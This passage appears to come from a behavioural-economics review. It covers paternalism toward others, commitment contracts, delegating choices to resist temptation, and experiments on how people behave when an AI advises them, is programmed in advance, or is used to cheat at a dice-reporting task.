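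They also misjudged what others would choose. The least patient architects expected recipients to take about €1.30 more today than the most patient architects expected. Patient architects therefore tended to think their strict limits would affect few people. Among architects who removed options, 29.5% of the most patient quarter underestimated how often their limits would change the outcome, compared with 9.0% of the least patient quarter. Another 100 architects could click a button to see what earlier participants had chosen, but about 40% of those who restricted recipients never clicked it.

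### Harsher commitment contracts for others

People can also restrict someone's options to support a goal that person has set. *Choosing more aggressive commitment contracts for others than for the self* (Brimhall, Tannenbaum and VanEpps, 2023) examines contracts under which a person loses money whenever she breaks a resolution, such as $100 for each week she exercises fewer than three times. The money goes either to an organisation she supports or, in the harsher version, to one she opposes. Participants generally considered the harsher version more effective but less moral.

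| Task or goal | Participants | Chose the harsher contract for themselves | Chose it for someone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding letters in a text, for real money | 252 | 4% | 33% |
| A New Year's resolution | 400 | 38% | 51% |
| Exercising three times a week | 1,001 | 39% | 50% |
| Exercising to lose weight | 1,106 | 46% | 58% for a stranger, 45% for a close friend |

The gap in the experiment with real money is probably inflated. Participants who chose for a partner earned more if the partner made fewer mistakes, but each mistake sent the partner's money, not their own, to an organisation the partner opposed, so they could gain from a harsh contract without facing its main drawback. In the other three experiments, where the choices were hypothetical and nobody had anything to gain, the gap was 11 to 13 percentage points.

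Brimhall and colleagues explain the gap by people's belief that harsh contracts work better on others than on themselves. In the experiment with 1,001 participants, this difference in expected effectiveness statistically accounted for more than 70% of the gap. Participants did not seem to care less about the moral drawback when choosing for someone else. This evidence is correlational, so some participants may have adjusted their ratings to fit their choices, although half gave their ratings before choosing.

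These participants were supporting the recipient's own plan, unlike an architect who imposes her ideal of patience. Any disagreement with him was about how much pressure he needed. The results don't show whether people are too lenient with themselves or too quick to assume that strangers lack willpower. Participants treated close friends like themselves, as they usually did in the experiments with money, which suggests that the belief that someone needs a harsh contract depends on knowing little about them.

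### People who refuse to intervene

In Cologne, 38% of the architects never removed an option in the main part of the experiment. They were about as patient as the other architects, and they made similar choices when they had to pick one option for the recipient. They differed mainly in being unwilling to force their view on the recipient. One wrote, "I will not dictate anyone's choice, even though I have a strong opinion."

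In *Free to Fail?*, Bartling, Cappelen and colleagues (2023) measured this reluctance among more than 14,000 Americans. Each participant learned about a worker who was about to turn down a certain $4 for a bet with an even chance of $10 or nothing. The worker had the odds wrong and would have preferred the $4 if he had known the true odds. About a third of participants were willing to take the choice away from him and give him the $4. When they could instead tell him the true odds and let him choose, more than 80% did so. It made little difference whether he had miscalculated the odds or received false information.

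Other participants had to pick one of the two options for him. About 70% gave him the $4, so about 30% gave him the bet although they had been told he would not want it if he understood it. Some of them may have read carelessly, but Bartling and colleagues estimate that 17.5% of the population judge a person's welfare in this situation by a standard that conflicts with his own preferences. They classify a further 35.4% as willing to override his choice in order to give him what he prefers, and 34.4% as willing to inform him but not restrict him. The mistake in this experiment concerned risk, so the percentages may differ for impatience.

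People are also less likely to remove options when they decide together. In *Groups are more Libertarian than Individuals* (Doerrenberg, Feldhaus and colleagues, 2023), architects faced a menu like the one in Cologne, with payments today and in six months. When deciding alone, 40% removed at least one option, compared with 11% of pairs who had to agree in an online chat. More pairs advised against an option instead (62.5%, compared with 39.6% of individuals).

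Only 14% of the pairs' opening proposals involved removing anything, so persuasion during the chat does not explain the difference. People who had removed options when deciding alone often did not suggest it to a partner. In a further experiment, architects also removed fewer options when they had to announce their decisions to others. Doerrenberg and colleagues conclude that people who favour restrictions hold back in front of others. This complicates the idea that people choose patiently for others because of a social norm. Many people may approve of patience but expect disapproval if others see them enforce it.

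### Whether recipients share the ideal

Someone who isn't tempted by another person's $30 may choose the $35 for him either to protect his long-run plans from temptation or to follow her own ideal of patience. Her choice alone doesn't show which. The delayed menus in Cologne separate the two motives, and with those menus the architects followed their own ideals. Patience on another person's behalf is therefore weak evidence that the chooser is protecting that person's long-run plans. The same doubt applies to a patient AI delegate, since language models may fall back on their own defaults when they know little about a user.

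One reply is that choosers do no harm by acting on their ideals if the recipients share them, and most recipients in Cologne did choose patiently. Of the 103 who ranked payments over time, 79.6% put the most patient option first and 5.8% the least patient, so removing the least patient option left most recipients' first choice available.

The restriction matters for the few recipients who wanted that option. If they wanted it only because some of the money was immediate, the architect may still have served their long-run plans. The architects' choices for themselves are a partial test of this, because the researchers recruited architects and recipients from the same pool. Of 403 architects, including the extra 100, 12.4% chose the least patient option when the earlier payment was immediate and 7.9% when it was a week away.

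If a choice made a week ahead reflects what people plan for themselves, present bias explains roughly a third of these impatient choices. Most of the remaining people would have chosen the same option when planning ahead, so an architect who removed it would have overruled their plans as well as their immediate choices. Some of them may have answered carelessly, and the restriction would have saved those people from an error.

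Nobody asked the recipients months later whether they were glad of the restriction, and Ambuehl and colleagues take no position on whether it made them better off. Even a recipient who agrees that waiting is wise might object to having no choice, and Ambuehl and colleagues cite several experiments in which people were willing to pay to keep the right to make a decision themselves.

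## Handing a choice to someone else to resist temptation

Some people want to give up the right to decide. A woman who knows she will spend her wages on Friday night may ask her husband to keep them for her, and a student may ask a flatmate to hold her phone until she has finished revising. Both rely on another person to hold them to a plan. Unlike a locked savings account, the husband can return the money if the car breaks down.

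### What a delegate is worth

Suppose the student has β = 0.5 and δ = 1. An evening of revision takes 6 units of effort and brings her 10 units of benefit at exam time. The day before, effort and benefit both lie in the future, so she halves both. Revising is then worth 0.5 × (−6 + 10) = 2 to her, and as planner she wants to do it. When the evening comes, she halves only the benefit, so revising is worth −6 + 0.5 × 10 = −1, and as doer she skips it.

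If every evening were like this, a rule that she must always revise would be enough. But suppose that on half the evenings she has a headache, which raises the effort to 12. The effort of revising then outweighs the benefit, and even the planner would rather she rested. She has to choose an arrangement before she knows whether she will have a headache.

| Who decides | Ordinary evening (effort 6) | Headache (effort 12) | Value to the planner |
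|---|---|---|---|
| The student, on the evening | Skips: 0 | Skips: 0 | 0 |
| Nobody: she must always revise | Revises: 4 | Revises: −2 | 0.5 × (½ × 4 − ½ × 2) = 0.5 |
| A flatmate who can see how she feels | Revises: 4 | Rests: 0 | 0.5 × (½ × 4) = 1 |
| The flatmate, but she can overrule him | Skips: 0 | Rests: 0 | 0 |

If the flatmate always judges correctly, he is worth twice as much as the rule, because he excuses her when she has a headache. If he is right with probability p on both kinds of evening, he is worth 0.5 × (3p − 1), which is better than the rule only if p is above two thirds. He can't just take her word about the headache, because on an ordinary evening the doer has every reason to claim one.

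If she can overrule the person given the choice, he is no use to the planner. She will overrule him on ordinary evenings, and when she has a headache she would have rested without his permission anyway.

A naive student sees no need for a flatmate. She expects to revise on ordinary evenings and rest on the others without help, so she thinks keeping control is already worth 1. A student who partly foresees her present bias can make the same mistake. She skips revision on ordinary evenings whenever her β is below 0.6, so if it is 0.5 but she believes it is 0.7, she still expects to revise.

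Fedyk found that people make this mistake mainly about themselves. Laibson (2018) reports the estimates, which come from an online experiment with work, in *Private Paternalism, the Commitment Puzzle, and Model-Free Equilibrium*. Participants had an average β of 0.82. Their predictions about other people implied a β of 0.87, but their predictions about themselves implied 1.03, which means no present bias. The flatmate may therefore see that the student needs him even when she doesn't see it herself.

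### Private paternalism

Many organisations restrict people in ways that counteract present bias. Universities take attendance and assign weekly problem sets, and employers set deadlines and ask for progress reports. They rarely advertise these restrictions. Laibson remarks that no university would boast about blocking the wifi in its classrooms, and that universities prefer to mention their climbing walls.

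He calls this the commitment puzzle. If people were sophisticated, they would want such restrictions, and organisations would advertise them. If people were naive, they would not, and organisations could make more money exploiting their mistakes than correcting them.

Laibson's solution is that people often choose an organisation by its track record. Job applicants ask how satisfied an employer's employees are, and few work out how they would behave under its rules. An employer whose rules make people work hard, and who pays them accordingly, will have satisfied employees and attract applicants who do not know that the rules are the reason. Laibson calls this private paternalism, meaning that private organisations restrict people's freedom in ways that benefit those people, although nobody asked for the restrictions.

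In his model, a worker who puts in effort e loses e²/2 in utility immediately and gets a reward of e later. The planner would choose an effort of 1. A worker with β = 0.5 who sets her own effort chooses 0.5. Looking back, former employees give the effort and the reward equal weight. Those who set their own effort rate the job at −0.125 + 0.5 = 0.375, and those whose employer insisted on an effort of 1 rate it at −0.5 + 1 = 0.5. An applicant who compares these ratings picks the strict employer. A naive applicant would dislike the rules if she read them, so the employer does not draw attention to them.

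The worker must also be unable to quit immediately. When the hard work begins, the doer would prefer an easier job, and only the difficulty of changing jobs keeps her in this one. That difficulty serves the same function as a flatmate whom the student cannot overrule.

Applicants who rely on their own predictions of how hard they will work are easy to exploit. An employer can offer a naive worker excellent pay for extremely hard work, knowing she will do less once she starts and accept a much lower wage. She may end up worse off than if she had never taken the job. Laibson thinks contracts like this are common for gyms and credit cards but unusual in employment, where people complain of being overworked, not of being allowed to slack off.

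The argument is theoretical, and organisations have other reasons for the same rules. An employer profits from punctual work whether or not it is good for the employee. Laibson cites the economic historian Gregory Clark, who wrote that workers in the Industrial Revolution "effectively hired the capitalists to discipline and coerce them". But many may have accepted factory discipline only because they needed the wages.

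Track records are also an imperfect guide. Employees' satisfaction today is weak evidence of how good their pension will be in thirty years or whether they will develop a lung disease in twenty. Disgruntled employees don't appear in recruitment videos, and a new service has few past users to ask.

Private paternalism works least well at home, where there is usually nobody to enforce limits. Laibson says that his wife is excellent at making him turn off his computer, but that he goes to McDonald's whenever she isn't with him. It is also hard to tell before marriage how well a spouse will monitor, and people choose spouses for other reasons.

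### Why few people buy commitment

Products that people buy purely to restrict themselves are rare. Laibson lists only a few, such as software that blocks websites and alarm clocks that jump off the nightstand. Most of the evidence that people want such products comes from experiments in which economists designed the restriction. Participants who accept a restriction for free are rarely willing to pay for it. When Augenblick, Niederle and Sprenger offered people a way to bind themselves to a plan for tedious work, 59% wanted it for free, but almost nobody would pay 25 cents for it.

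Naivety is one explanation for low demand for rigid commitment, but a sophisticated person may also refuse a strict rule because she cannot predict her circumstances. If the student has a headache on three evenings out of four, a rule that she must always revise is worth 0.5 × (¼ × 4 − ¾ × 2) = −0.25 to her. The flatmate, who can excuse her on those evenings, is still worth 0.5. Low demand for rigid commitment therefore does not show that people would refuse a delegate who can make exceptions.

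### Paying to avoid temptation

In the β-δ model, the student gains from a delegate only if she would otherwise give in. But resisting temptation may itself be unpleasant, which would give even someone who expects to succeed a reason to have the temptation removed. The economists Gul and Pesendorfer modeled this in 2001. Toussaert (2018), in *Eliciting temptation and self-control through menu choices*, tested their model with 120 participants at New York University.

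Participants spent 45 minutes watching a number that changed every second. At five random moments, they had to type the last number they had seen, and they earned $2 for each correct answer. Everyone had also written down a strange event from their own life, and an assistant had picked the most entertaining story. The temptation was to read this gossip during the task, which meant giving up the payment for one of the five answers.

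Beforehand, they ranked three arrangements: no access to the story, certain access to it, and a free choice during the task. In Gul and Pesendorfer's model, an arrangement A is worth

V(A) = max [u(x) + v(x)] − max v(y)

where x and y are options in A, u is how good an option is by the person's own considered judgement, and v is how tempting it is. The person picks the option with the highest sum of the two, but the most tempting option on offer costs her something whether she picks it or not.

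Suppose a participant expects to answer everything correctly and cares only about money, so u is 10 without the story and 8 with it. Let v be 1 with the story and 0 without it. No access is then worth 10, and certain access is worth 8 + 1 − 1 = 8. With a free choice she resists, since 10 is more than 8 + 1, but the struggle reduces the value to 10 − 1 = 9. She therefore ranks no access first, free choice second and certain access last. If v is 3 with the story, she gives in, since 8 + 3 is more than 10. Free choice is then worth 11 − 3 = 8, the same as certain access. A sophisticated person with ordinary present bias would also rank no access first and the other two equally, because she knows that she would read the story if given the choice.

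Of the 120 participants, 36% gave the first ranking and only 2.5% gave the second. Toussaert then asked participants to give up small sums, or extra minutes on the task, to get the arrangements they preferred. The 36% falls to 23% if we count only those who were willing.

People who thought they might sometimes give in could also have chosen this ranking, but nearly all who chose it correctly predicted that they would resist. Toussaert gave half of all participants the free choice regardless of their ranking. Of these, only one person with the first ranking read the story, compared with over 20% of the others. Participants with a free choice also did somewhat worse at the task, perhaps because resisting the story distracted them.

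34% of people ranked the free choice first, so many did not want the temptation removed. The stakes were also low, since those who wanted the story removed would pay an average of only 14 cents to have no access to it instead of a free choice.

Raio and Glimcher (2021), in *Quantifying the subjective cost of self-control in humans*, found that hungry dieters would pay more to avoid a tempting food. They gave each dieter $10 and asked how much of it she would pay to avoid 30 minutes with a food she found especially tempting. They repeated the question over the next half hour, with the food in front of her. Each answer had a 2% chance of counting, in an auction that rewarded honest bids.

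| Condition | Dieters | Average bid | Ate the food |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 32 | $1.57 | 22% |
| $15 penalty for eating | 34 | $2.85 | None |
| Forearm in ice water for three minutes beforehand, to cause stress | 31 | $3.38 | 23% |
| Ice water and penalty | 31 | $2.74 | None |

Adding stress to the penalty did not raise bids further, but the ice water did not raise cortisol, a stress hormone, in that group either. In a final experiment, average bids rose from $1.16 for a food the dieter found only slightly tempting to $4.96 for the most tempting one.

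Raio and Glimcher interpret the bids as the cost of self-control, but the bids could also reflect a fear of failing. If a dieter in the first group thought she had a 22% chance of eating the food, and would pay about $7 to keep to her diet, she should bid about $1.57 even if resisting took no effort. Consistent with this, the dieters who ate the food had bid more than the others. The penalty group's bids are harder to explain this way, because nobody in that group ate anything, although they may have overestimated the risk. Dieters may also have bid partly because they were given $10 and asked how to spend it, since they paid over a dollar to avoid food that hardly tempted them.

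*Neural and Behavioral Evidence for an Intrinsic Cost of Self-Control* reports that people who tend to avoid mental effort also have less effective self-control, which is further evidence that resisting temptation takes effort. If it does, people may want help even with temptations they would have resisted, and counting how often they give in will underestimate what a delegate is worth to them. But in both sets of experiments, participants paid to have a temptation removed and did not hand the decision to anyone else.

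### Avoiding regret and effort

People also hand over decisions that involve no temptation. Steffel and Williams's *Delegating Decisions* reports eight experiments in which people were more likely to delegate a choice when they found it difficult. The importance of the decision and the other person's expertise made no difference. Participants worried that the result might disappoint them and that they might regret choosing it, but only the expected regret led directly to delegation.

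In a pilot study, 196 people imagined facing a choice between two ice cream flavours they liked about equally, and then not enjoying the one they got. On a scale from 1 to 7, they rated their own responsibility at 5.9 if they had picked the flavour themselves and 4.5 if they had left it to the server. They held the server more responsible when she had chosen, but even then they blamed themselves more than her.

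Someone who wants to avoid regret has different needs from someone who wants to avoid temptation. The ice cream customer likes both flavours and is happy for anyone to pick. The student needs a flatmate who will make her revise when she would rather not. A flatmate who picked at random would help her less than a simple rule would.

People may also delegate because they don't want to think. In *When Decisions Require Consideration, People Give Up Control*, Dykstra, Exley and colleagues (2025) gave 674 American online workers 16 investment problems. In one, participants could choose $2 for certain or one of four bets, ranging from an even chance of $3 or $1.50 to an even chance of $6 or nothing. For each problem, they could pay 25 cents to have their own choice carried out or accept the choice of "Pat", an earlier participant who had mostly chosen what others chose. They did not know what Pat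 had picked.

One group of participants had already made their choices in an earlier round, and those choices would stand if they kept control. They handed over 31% of the problems, perhaps partly to save the fee. A second group was seeing the problems for the first time and had to pick an option to keep control. They handed over 55%. A third group had made the choices before but had to pick again to keep control. They handed over 46%, so unfamiliarity with the problems explains only part of the difference between the first two groups.

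Participants cared who was deciding. In another experiment, the share of problems they handed over was 17 percentage points lower when they knew Pat's choices were unusual. But even when the option would be picked at random instead, they gave up control 36% of the time if they had to consider the options and 21% if an earlier choice would stand.

This matters for studies of temptation because tempting choices are often tiring too. If the student lets her flatmate plan her evenings, she may be avoiding the effort of planning rather than the temptation. To find out which, experimenters should compare tempting choices with untempting ones that take just as much thought.

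Dykstra and colleagues also asked people to predict who would give up control. These people expected women to do so 11 to 12 percentage points more often than men, but there was no consistent difference in the experiment. Someone who offers to take over a decision may therefore misjudge who would welcome the offer.

### Delegating in order to indulge

If handing over a decision reduces responsibility, people can also delegate to do things they would feel bad about doing themselves. In three experiments in Hamman, Loewenstein and Weber's *Self-interest Through Delegation*, participants either decided how much money to share with a recipient or hired an agent to decide for them. Recipients received much less when an agent decided, often close to nothing. Participants could avoid being openly selfish by hiring an agent who would share little on their behalf.

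Hagen, Krishna and McFerran found something similar with food in *Outsourcing Responsibility for Indulgent Food Consumption to Prevent Negative Affect*. They supplied free drinks to three seminar groups at an American university. Students could take a cup that was already half full or pour their own. When the drinks were chocolate milk and eggnog, 50 of the 52 students who had one (96%) took a cup that someone else had poured. When the drinks were almond milk and a blueberry drink, 16 of 36 (44%) did. Each group was offered only healthy or only unhealthy drinks, and students could copy one another, so the evidence is weaker than the number of students suggests.

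A larger online experiment tested whether guilt was the reason. Its 607 participants imagined choosing a dessert and rated their preference on a scale from 0 (serving themselves) to 100 (having someone else serve them). The average was 48 for fruit and 63 for cake, but 53 for cake when participants read that they had exercised, were well below their calorie limit for the day and had no reason to feel guilty.

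Participants expected about the same amount of food whoever served it. This is evidence against self-control as another possible motive for wanting to be served, since people who wanted to be served so they would eat less would expect a smaller portion from someone else. The evidence isn't decisive, because participants were asked who should serve if they wanted to enjoy the food as much as possible, which gave dieters who wanted help eating less little chance to say so.

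In these experiments people had already decided what to eat and only let someone else serve it. But earlier work by Hagen and colleagues found that when food came in ready-made portions, people chose unhealthy food more often and took larger amounts of it. They felt less responsible because they had been less involved in serving it. In Shefrin and Thaler's model, guilt is one of the two ways the planner restrains the doer, so a person who avoids guilt may eat more cake as well as enjoy it more.

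The person who takes over the decision may make matters worse. Laran's snack experiments suggest that a dieter who lets a friend order for her could easily end up with a doughnut. A stranger might instead be too strict, like the people who chose harsh contracts for strangers in Brimhall and colleagues' experiments.

### Whether delegating weakens self-control later

Even if a delegate prevents one lapse, giving up control might make the next temptation harder to resist. Usta and Häubl (2010) argue this in *Self-Regulatory Strength and Consumers’ Relinquishment of Decision Control*. They rely on a theory that self-control draws on a limited resource, which any effort to control oneself uses up. They argue that people like to think of themselves as free to choose, so handing over a decision threatens their self-esteem, and coping with the threat drains the resource.

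In one experiment, 53 students imagined choosing between two hotels in the Bahamas. Some picked a hotel themselves, and others learned that an experienced travel agent had picked one for them. Before and after the task, everyone held down a keyboard key for as long as they could. The time fell more among students whose hotel the agent had chosen, although they had put less effort into the decision.

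In a second experiment, the effect disappeared when participants could affirm their belief in free will. In two more experiments, people who recalled delegating a decision then showed less self-control than people who recalled making one themselves.

Usta and Häubl imposed the delegation in the first two experiments so that the results would not depend on who likes to delegate. But being told where you will stay is different from asking a flatmate to help you choose. The last two experiments included decisions that people had delegated voluntarily, but relied on their memories of those decisions. Students who had just lost their say over the hotel may also have been less willing to make an effort at a task as boring as holding down a key.

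The theory that self-control runs down with use is in doubt. If it were true, the dieters in Raio and Glimcher's experiments should have bid more and more as they sat in front of the food, but on average their bids stayed level over half an hour. Raio and Glimcher cite a growing body of research in which performance does not necessarily fall as people keep exerting control, as long as the effort still seems worthwhile to them.

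Other evidence is mixed. *Tracking Self-Control* compared a task in which people had to hold back a habitual response with one that demanded less self-control. Performance declined only in the first task, as the theory predicts. But people's sense of energy fell equally in both, and their pupils, which can indicate mental effort, changed in much the same way. If delegating does weaken self-control, a loss of motivation may explain it better than an exhausted resource.

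### Tests with both a temptation and another person

Most experiments on temptation or delegation study one without the other. In *An experiment on temptation and attitude towards paternalism*, Krawczyk and Woźny studied both by giving one person control over another's temptation. They invited 199 people in Warsaw, mostly students, to a free lunch of either a burger or turkey. People in an earlier survey had generally rated the burger as more tempting and the turkey as much healthier.

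Each guest decided whether another guest's menu would offer only the burger, only the turkey or a free choice. Guests also received 5 złoty, a little over €1, from which they could reward the person who had set their menu. They stated a reward for each of the three menus before they knew which one they had, and the researchers tripled whatever they gave. Finally, guests could commit to one of the dishes for a later lunch.

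Two reasons for wanting a restriction lead to different reactions when it is imposed at the moment of choice. A present-biased guest may want turkey for next month's lunch but a burger now, so she should resent someone who takes the burger away at lunchtime, while a guest who finds the burger a strain to resist should be grateful.

On average, guests gave the largest rewards for a free choice, and about two thirds of them left the choice open for the other guest. But 20.6% bound themselves to a dish for the later lunch. Krawczyk and Woźny compared each guest's reward for a free choice with her reward for whichever restricted menu she rewarded more. Guests who had bound themselves rewarded the free choice 0.6 złoty less on average, while the rest rewarded it 0.14 złoty more. About half of those who bound themselves also restricted the other guest's menu, compared with 28% of the rest.

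Krawczyk and Woźny conclude that some people are glad to have a temptation removed, as in Gul and Pesendorfer's model, but the guests' choices have other possible explanations. Some guests restricted themselves or others to the burger, which would not help anyone resist it. Someone who prefers turkey loses nothing when a stranger takes the burger away, and may reward the stranger for guessing correctly. A strong preference for one dish did not fully explain why guests who restricted themselves also restricted others, but a general dislike of choosing might.

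Krawczyk and Woźny review earlier experiments with mixed results on whether the same people restrict both themselves and others. Uhl paid people to turn up early in the morning and found that similar numbers imposed a commitment on themselves and on others. However, people who did one were no more likely to do the other. Le Lec and Tarroux let participants decide which websites they or another person could visit during a session. Most removed unwanted sites from their own list but gave other people a longer list.

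The lunch guests reacted to a restriction that a stranger imposed without their asking, so the result concerns gratitude rather than delegation. There is little evidence that people deliberately hand over decisions to resist temptation, although Laibson recognises the motive in his own marriage.

A more direct test would involve someone such as a money guard, a friend or relative who keeps a person's cash for her, or a savings monitor, who checks whether she is saving. Researchers could offer this help to some people a week before payday and to others on payday itself. If people want to resist temptation, they should accept more readily a week ahead, prefer someone strict, and try to get their money back on payday. If they want to avoid effort or regret, they should be just as willing to accept on payday. If they want to indulge without guilt, they should look for someone lenient.

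## How people behave when an AI advises or acts for them

A woman who instructs an AI delegate about her own $30 faces the temptation herself, unlike someone who chooses for another person. Using a machine could still make her more patient if it made the decision feel remote or led her to decide earlier. Researchers have tested parts of this idea, though mostly with choices about fairness and honesty.

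### Waiting for an AI adviser

The most direct evidence on patience, from *Time Is Shrinking in the Eye of AI* by Yuanyuan Li and colleagues, suggests instead that people become less patient when dealing with an AI. Petrova (2026) describes each of the experiments in *Artificial intelligence makes consumers more impatient*. In the first, participants imagined booking a holiday and asked either a human travel specialist or a chatbot for advice. Everyone waited 20 seconds and then, before seeing their travel options, chose between a rebate of $30 immediately and $35 in four weeks. Participants dealing with the chatbot chose the $30 significantly more often, and they also felt that four weeks was further away. Petrova gives no effect sizes, so the differences could be small.

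Li and colleagues explain the result with an internal clock. People associate AI with speed, and thinking about speed makes the clock tick faster. More ticks then pass during the same wait, so delays seem longer, including the four weeks still to come.

Suppose a man without present bias can have $30 now or $35 in four weeks, and a reward loses 13% of its value to him for every four weeks he has to wait. The $35 is worth $30.45 to him, so he waits. If the four weeks feel like five, it is worth only about $29.40, and he takes the $30. He would make the same switch if both payments were delayed by a year, so a distorted sense of time can make people impatient without making them present-biased.

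Three further experiments support the explanation:

- When Li and colleagues told participants that the AI took extra time to analyse the data, the difference between AI and human advisers disappeared.
- Participants who asked for investment advice were less patient with an AI only if they had to wait 15 seconds for it. When the advice came at once, the adviser made no difference.
- In a choice about a rebate on a mobile phone, the AI made people less patient when the delay was "one month" but not when the researchers gave a date, such as October 17.

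Two other experiments complicate the claim that AI makes people impatient. In one, participants chose between food assistance that paid more each week for nine weeks and assistance that paid less each week for fifteen. Those waiting for an AI leaned towards the fifteen weeks. In the other, those waiting for an AI leaned towards car loans with higher monthly payments that ended sooner. Li and colleagues' account fits both results, because a period that feels longer is more attractive when it brings income and less attractive when it brings bills. But by the usual definition these participants became more patient, since an impatient person should want the larger weekly payments now and should put off paying for the car.

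Outside the laboratory, Li and colleagues compared car loans from the third quarter of 2022 across the industry with loans arranged through LendingTree, a platform that uses an algorithm to select offers. After they adjusted for credit scores, LendingTree's customers still had shorter loans. This matches the experiment on loans, but choosing a shorter loan is hardly a sign of impatience. The difference may not be an effect of AI either, because, as Li and colleagues acknowledge, people who use such platforms may be more sensitive to price, or keener to be out of debt, than people who borrow through a dealer or a bank. The data also cannot show whether the borrowers thought of the platform as an AI or waited for it.

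In all these experiments the participants made the choice themselves and the AI only advised them, so the results concern dealing with an AI more than delegating to one. The results may also depend on what people expect of the technology. People might no longer think of speed when they use an AI agent that works on a task for an hour, and the second experiment suggests that the difference would then disappear. However, *Psychological Distance and Algorithm Aversion* cites research by Efendić and colleagues in which slow responses undermined trust in predictions from algorithms but not from humans.

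### How people picture an AI

Kim and Duhachek argue in *Artificial Intelligence and Persuasion* (2020) that people picture AI systems concretely, although construal level theory says they picture anything remote abstractly. The theory would give a reason to expect patience if people pictured AI systems abstractly too. Kim and Duhachek's explanation is that people assume a machine has no goals of its own, so they think about how it does things rather than why. In studies with 1,668 participants in total, messages from artificial agents were more persuasive when they dealt with concrete, practical features than when they dealt with abstract ones.

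If the theory is right, thinking concretely should draw attention to the four-week delay and away from the extra $5. That would give a woman who pictures her AI delegate concretely no reason to become more patient. An AI meant to help her save might also do better to explain how to set up a payday transfer than to remind her why she wanted a pension.

The argument mainly removes a reason to expect patience and does less to establish impatience. Kim and Duhachek studied how people picture the agent, but a person might picture her AI concretely and still picture her savings abstractly. Calderon and colleagues also found that the link between distance and abstraction has largely failed to replicate. The effect in Kim and Duhachek's studies depended on whether the agent could learn from its surroundings, since people do not expect machines to do so. Users who are used to systems that learn and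 seem to pursue goals may picture them differently than the participants did in 2020.

Psychological distance may matter more for whether people use an AI at all. *Psychological Distance and Algorithm Aversion* considers this distance alongside algorithm aversion, a reluctance to rely on algorithms. The research it draws on has mixed findings. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey found that people avoid algorithms after seeing them make mistakes, though they will use an imperfect one if they can modify it even slightly. Logg, Minson and Moore found that people prefer algorithmic judgement to human judgement. Neither result shows how patiently someone will instruct an algorithm once she decides to use it. But the wish to modify it is a problem for someone who wants protection from temptation, because the student gains no protection from a flatmate she can overrule.

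### Instructing a machine in advance

Researchers have studied instructions to machines most closely in games about sharing. De Melo, Marsella and Gratch (2018), in *Social decisions and fairness change when people's interests are represented*, ran four experiments with online participants in the United States. Three used the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide a prize and neither gets anything if the other rejects the proposal. Participants also played the impunity game, in which a player who rejects a proposal loses only their own share.

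In the first experiment, 197 people divided 20 lottery tickets. Those who programmed a computer agent to make the offer gave away 7.2 tickets on average, compared with 6.4 for those who made it themselves. In the second, 198 people received an offer of only two or three tickets. They accepted it 62% of the time when they answered directly and 39% when they had programmed an agent to answer. Rejecting the offer meant giving up a small but certain gain on principle, so programming an agent seems to have made the gain less tempting.

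De Melo and colleagues propose that people act more fairly when they program an agent because programming makes them think through every situation that could arise and look for a rule that suits all of them. Distance does not explain the greater fairness. Participants who programmed an agent felt more distant from the other player than those who played directly (3.2 against 2.7 on a seven-point scale), but earlier research had linked distance to less fairness.

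The third experiment tested this by adding a group with no agent. Before the game, these participants stated on a form whether they would accept each possible offer from 0 to 20 tickets, and they then played according to their answers. They accepted 46% of the unfair offers, compared with 45% among participants who programmed an agent and 60% among those who responded in the moment. Filling in the form had about the same effect as programming the agent. With 300 participants in three groups, the comparison could have missed an effect of the agent itself of up to about ten percentage points in either direction.

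The form also changed two things at once: participants decided earlier, and they considered all the offers together. The second change probably mattered more, because participants completed the form only minutes before the game and the date of the prize was the same for everyone, so in the β-δ model they were no closer to being planners than the others. A person who tells an AI "take the later payment whenever it is at least $5 larger" also makes one rule for many cases, which might make them more consistent or more patient even if the first payment is due today.

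In the fourth experiment, 96 people sold mobile phones to a buyer who made poor offers and barely improved them. Between the first and last rounds, participants who negotiated directly lowered their demands by an average of 266 points out of a possible 760, while those who had trained an agent on example decisions lowered theirs by 80. But only 23% of those who used an agent reached an agreement, compared with 44% of those who negotiated directly, and participants who reached no agreement earned nothing.

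### The hot car

A later study by the same researchers used a choice closer to temptation. Pacific Standard's *Will Autonomous Vehicles Make Us Better People?* describes the study's first experiment, in which 96 Americans played ten rounds of a game in groups of four. In each round their car came to a stop, and they could turn on the air conditioning for their own comfort or leave it off to save energy, which was better for everyone. Half decided at that moment, and half programmed a self-driving car in advance. Those who programmed the car left the air conditioning off significantly more often.

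USC Institute for Creative Technologies' *Programming Autonomous Machines Ahead of Time Promotes Selfless Decision Making* (2019) describes five experiments with 1,225 participants in total. *Human Cooperation When Acting Through Autonomous Machines* concludes that programming a machine makes people notice selfish short-term rewards less. This resembles the idea that people resist a temptation better when they do not feel it, although no participant in these experiments felt the physical discomfort of a hot car.

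Cosmos' *User-programmed autonomous vehicles favour cooperation over competition* reports that the programmers cooperated more even when they could reprogram the car during the game. The student who could overrule her flatmate was tempted again every evening, but the programmers may not have been tempted again, perhaps because they were still thinking about rules or because changing the program took more trouble than leaving it alone.

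Leaving the air conditioning off is both generous and far-sighted, so the experiments cannot show that programming made people more patient. The same problem affects *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma*, because players in a collective risk dilemma give up money to prevent a later loss to the whole group, which either a patient or a generous person would do.

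### Cheating through a machine

If giving instructions always strengthened people's better intentions, it should also make them more honest. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, found the reverse. Their 597 participants saw ten rolls of a die and earned one cent for each point they reported, so lying paid. When people reported the rolls themselves, 95% were completely honest. The others had to use a simple machine, and their honesty depended on how they instructed it:

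- Among those who wrote a rule for each of the six possible rolls, about 75% were honest.
- Among those who trained the machine by choosing one of three sets of examples, about 50% were honest.
- Among those who set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit", about 15% chose full accuracy.

A second experiment, with 801 people who could choose whether to delegate, gave almost the same percentages among those who did.

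Köbis and colleagues explain the differences by how openly a person has to ask for a lie. Someone who turns a dial towards profit can leave the lie to the machine, without writing an instruction she knows is dishonest, such as "if the die shows 1, report 6". The students who preferred to let someone else pour their chocolate milk may have had a similar motive.

The people who wrote rules don't fit de Melo and colleagues' explanation well. They too decided in advance and considered every case, yet they were less honest than people who reported the rolls one by one. Planning ahead may affect norms of fairness and honesty differently. Or using the machine may have made participants feel less responsible, which outweighed any benefit of thinking ahead. Köbis and colleagues had no group that wrote rules without a machine, so they could not tell these two explanations apart.

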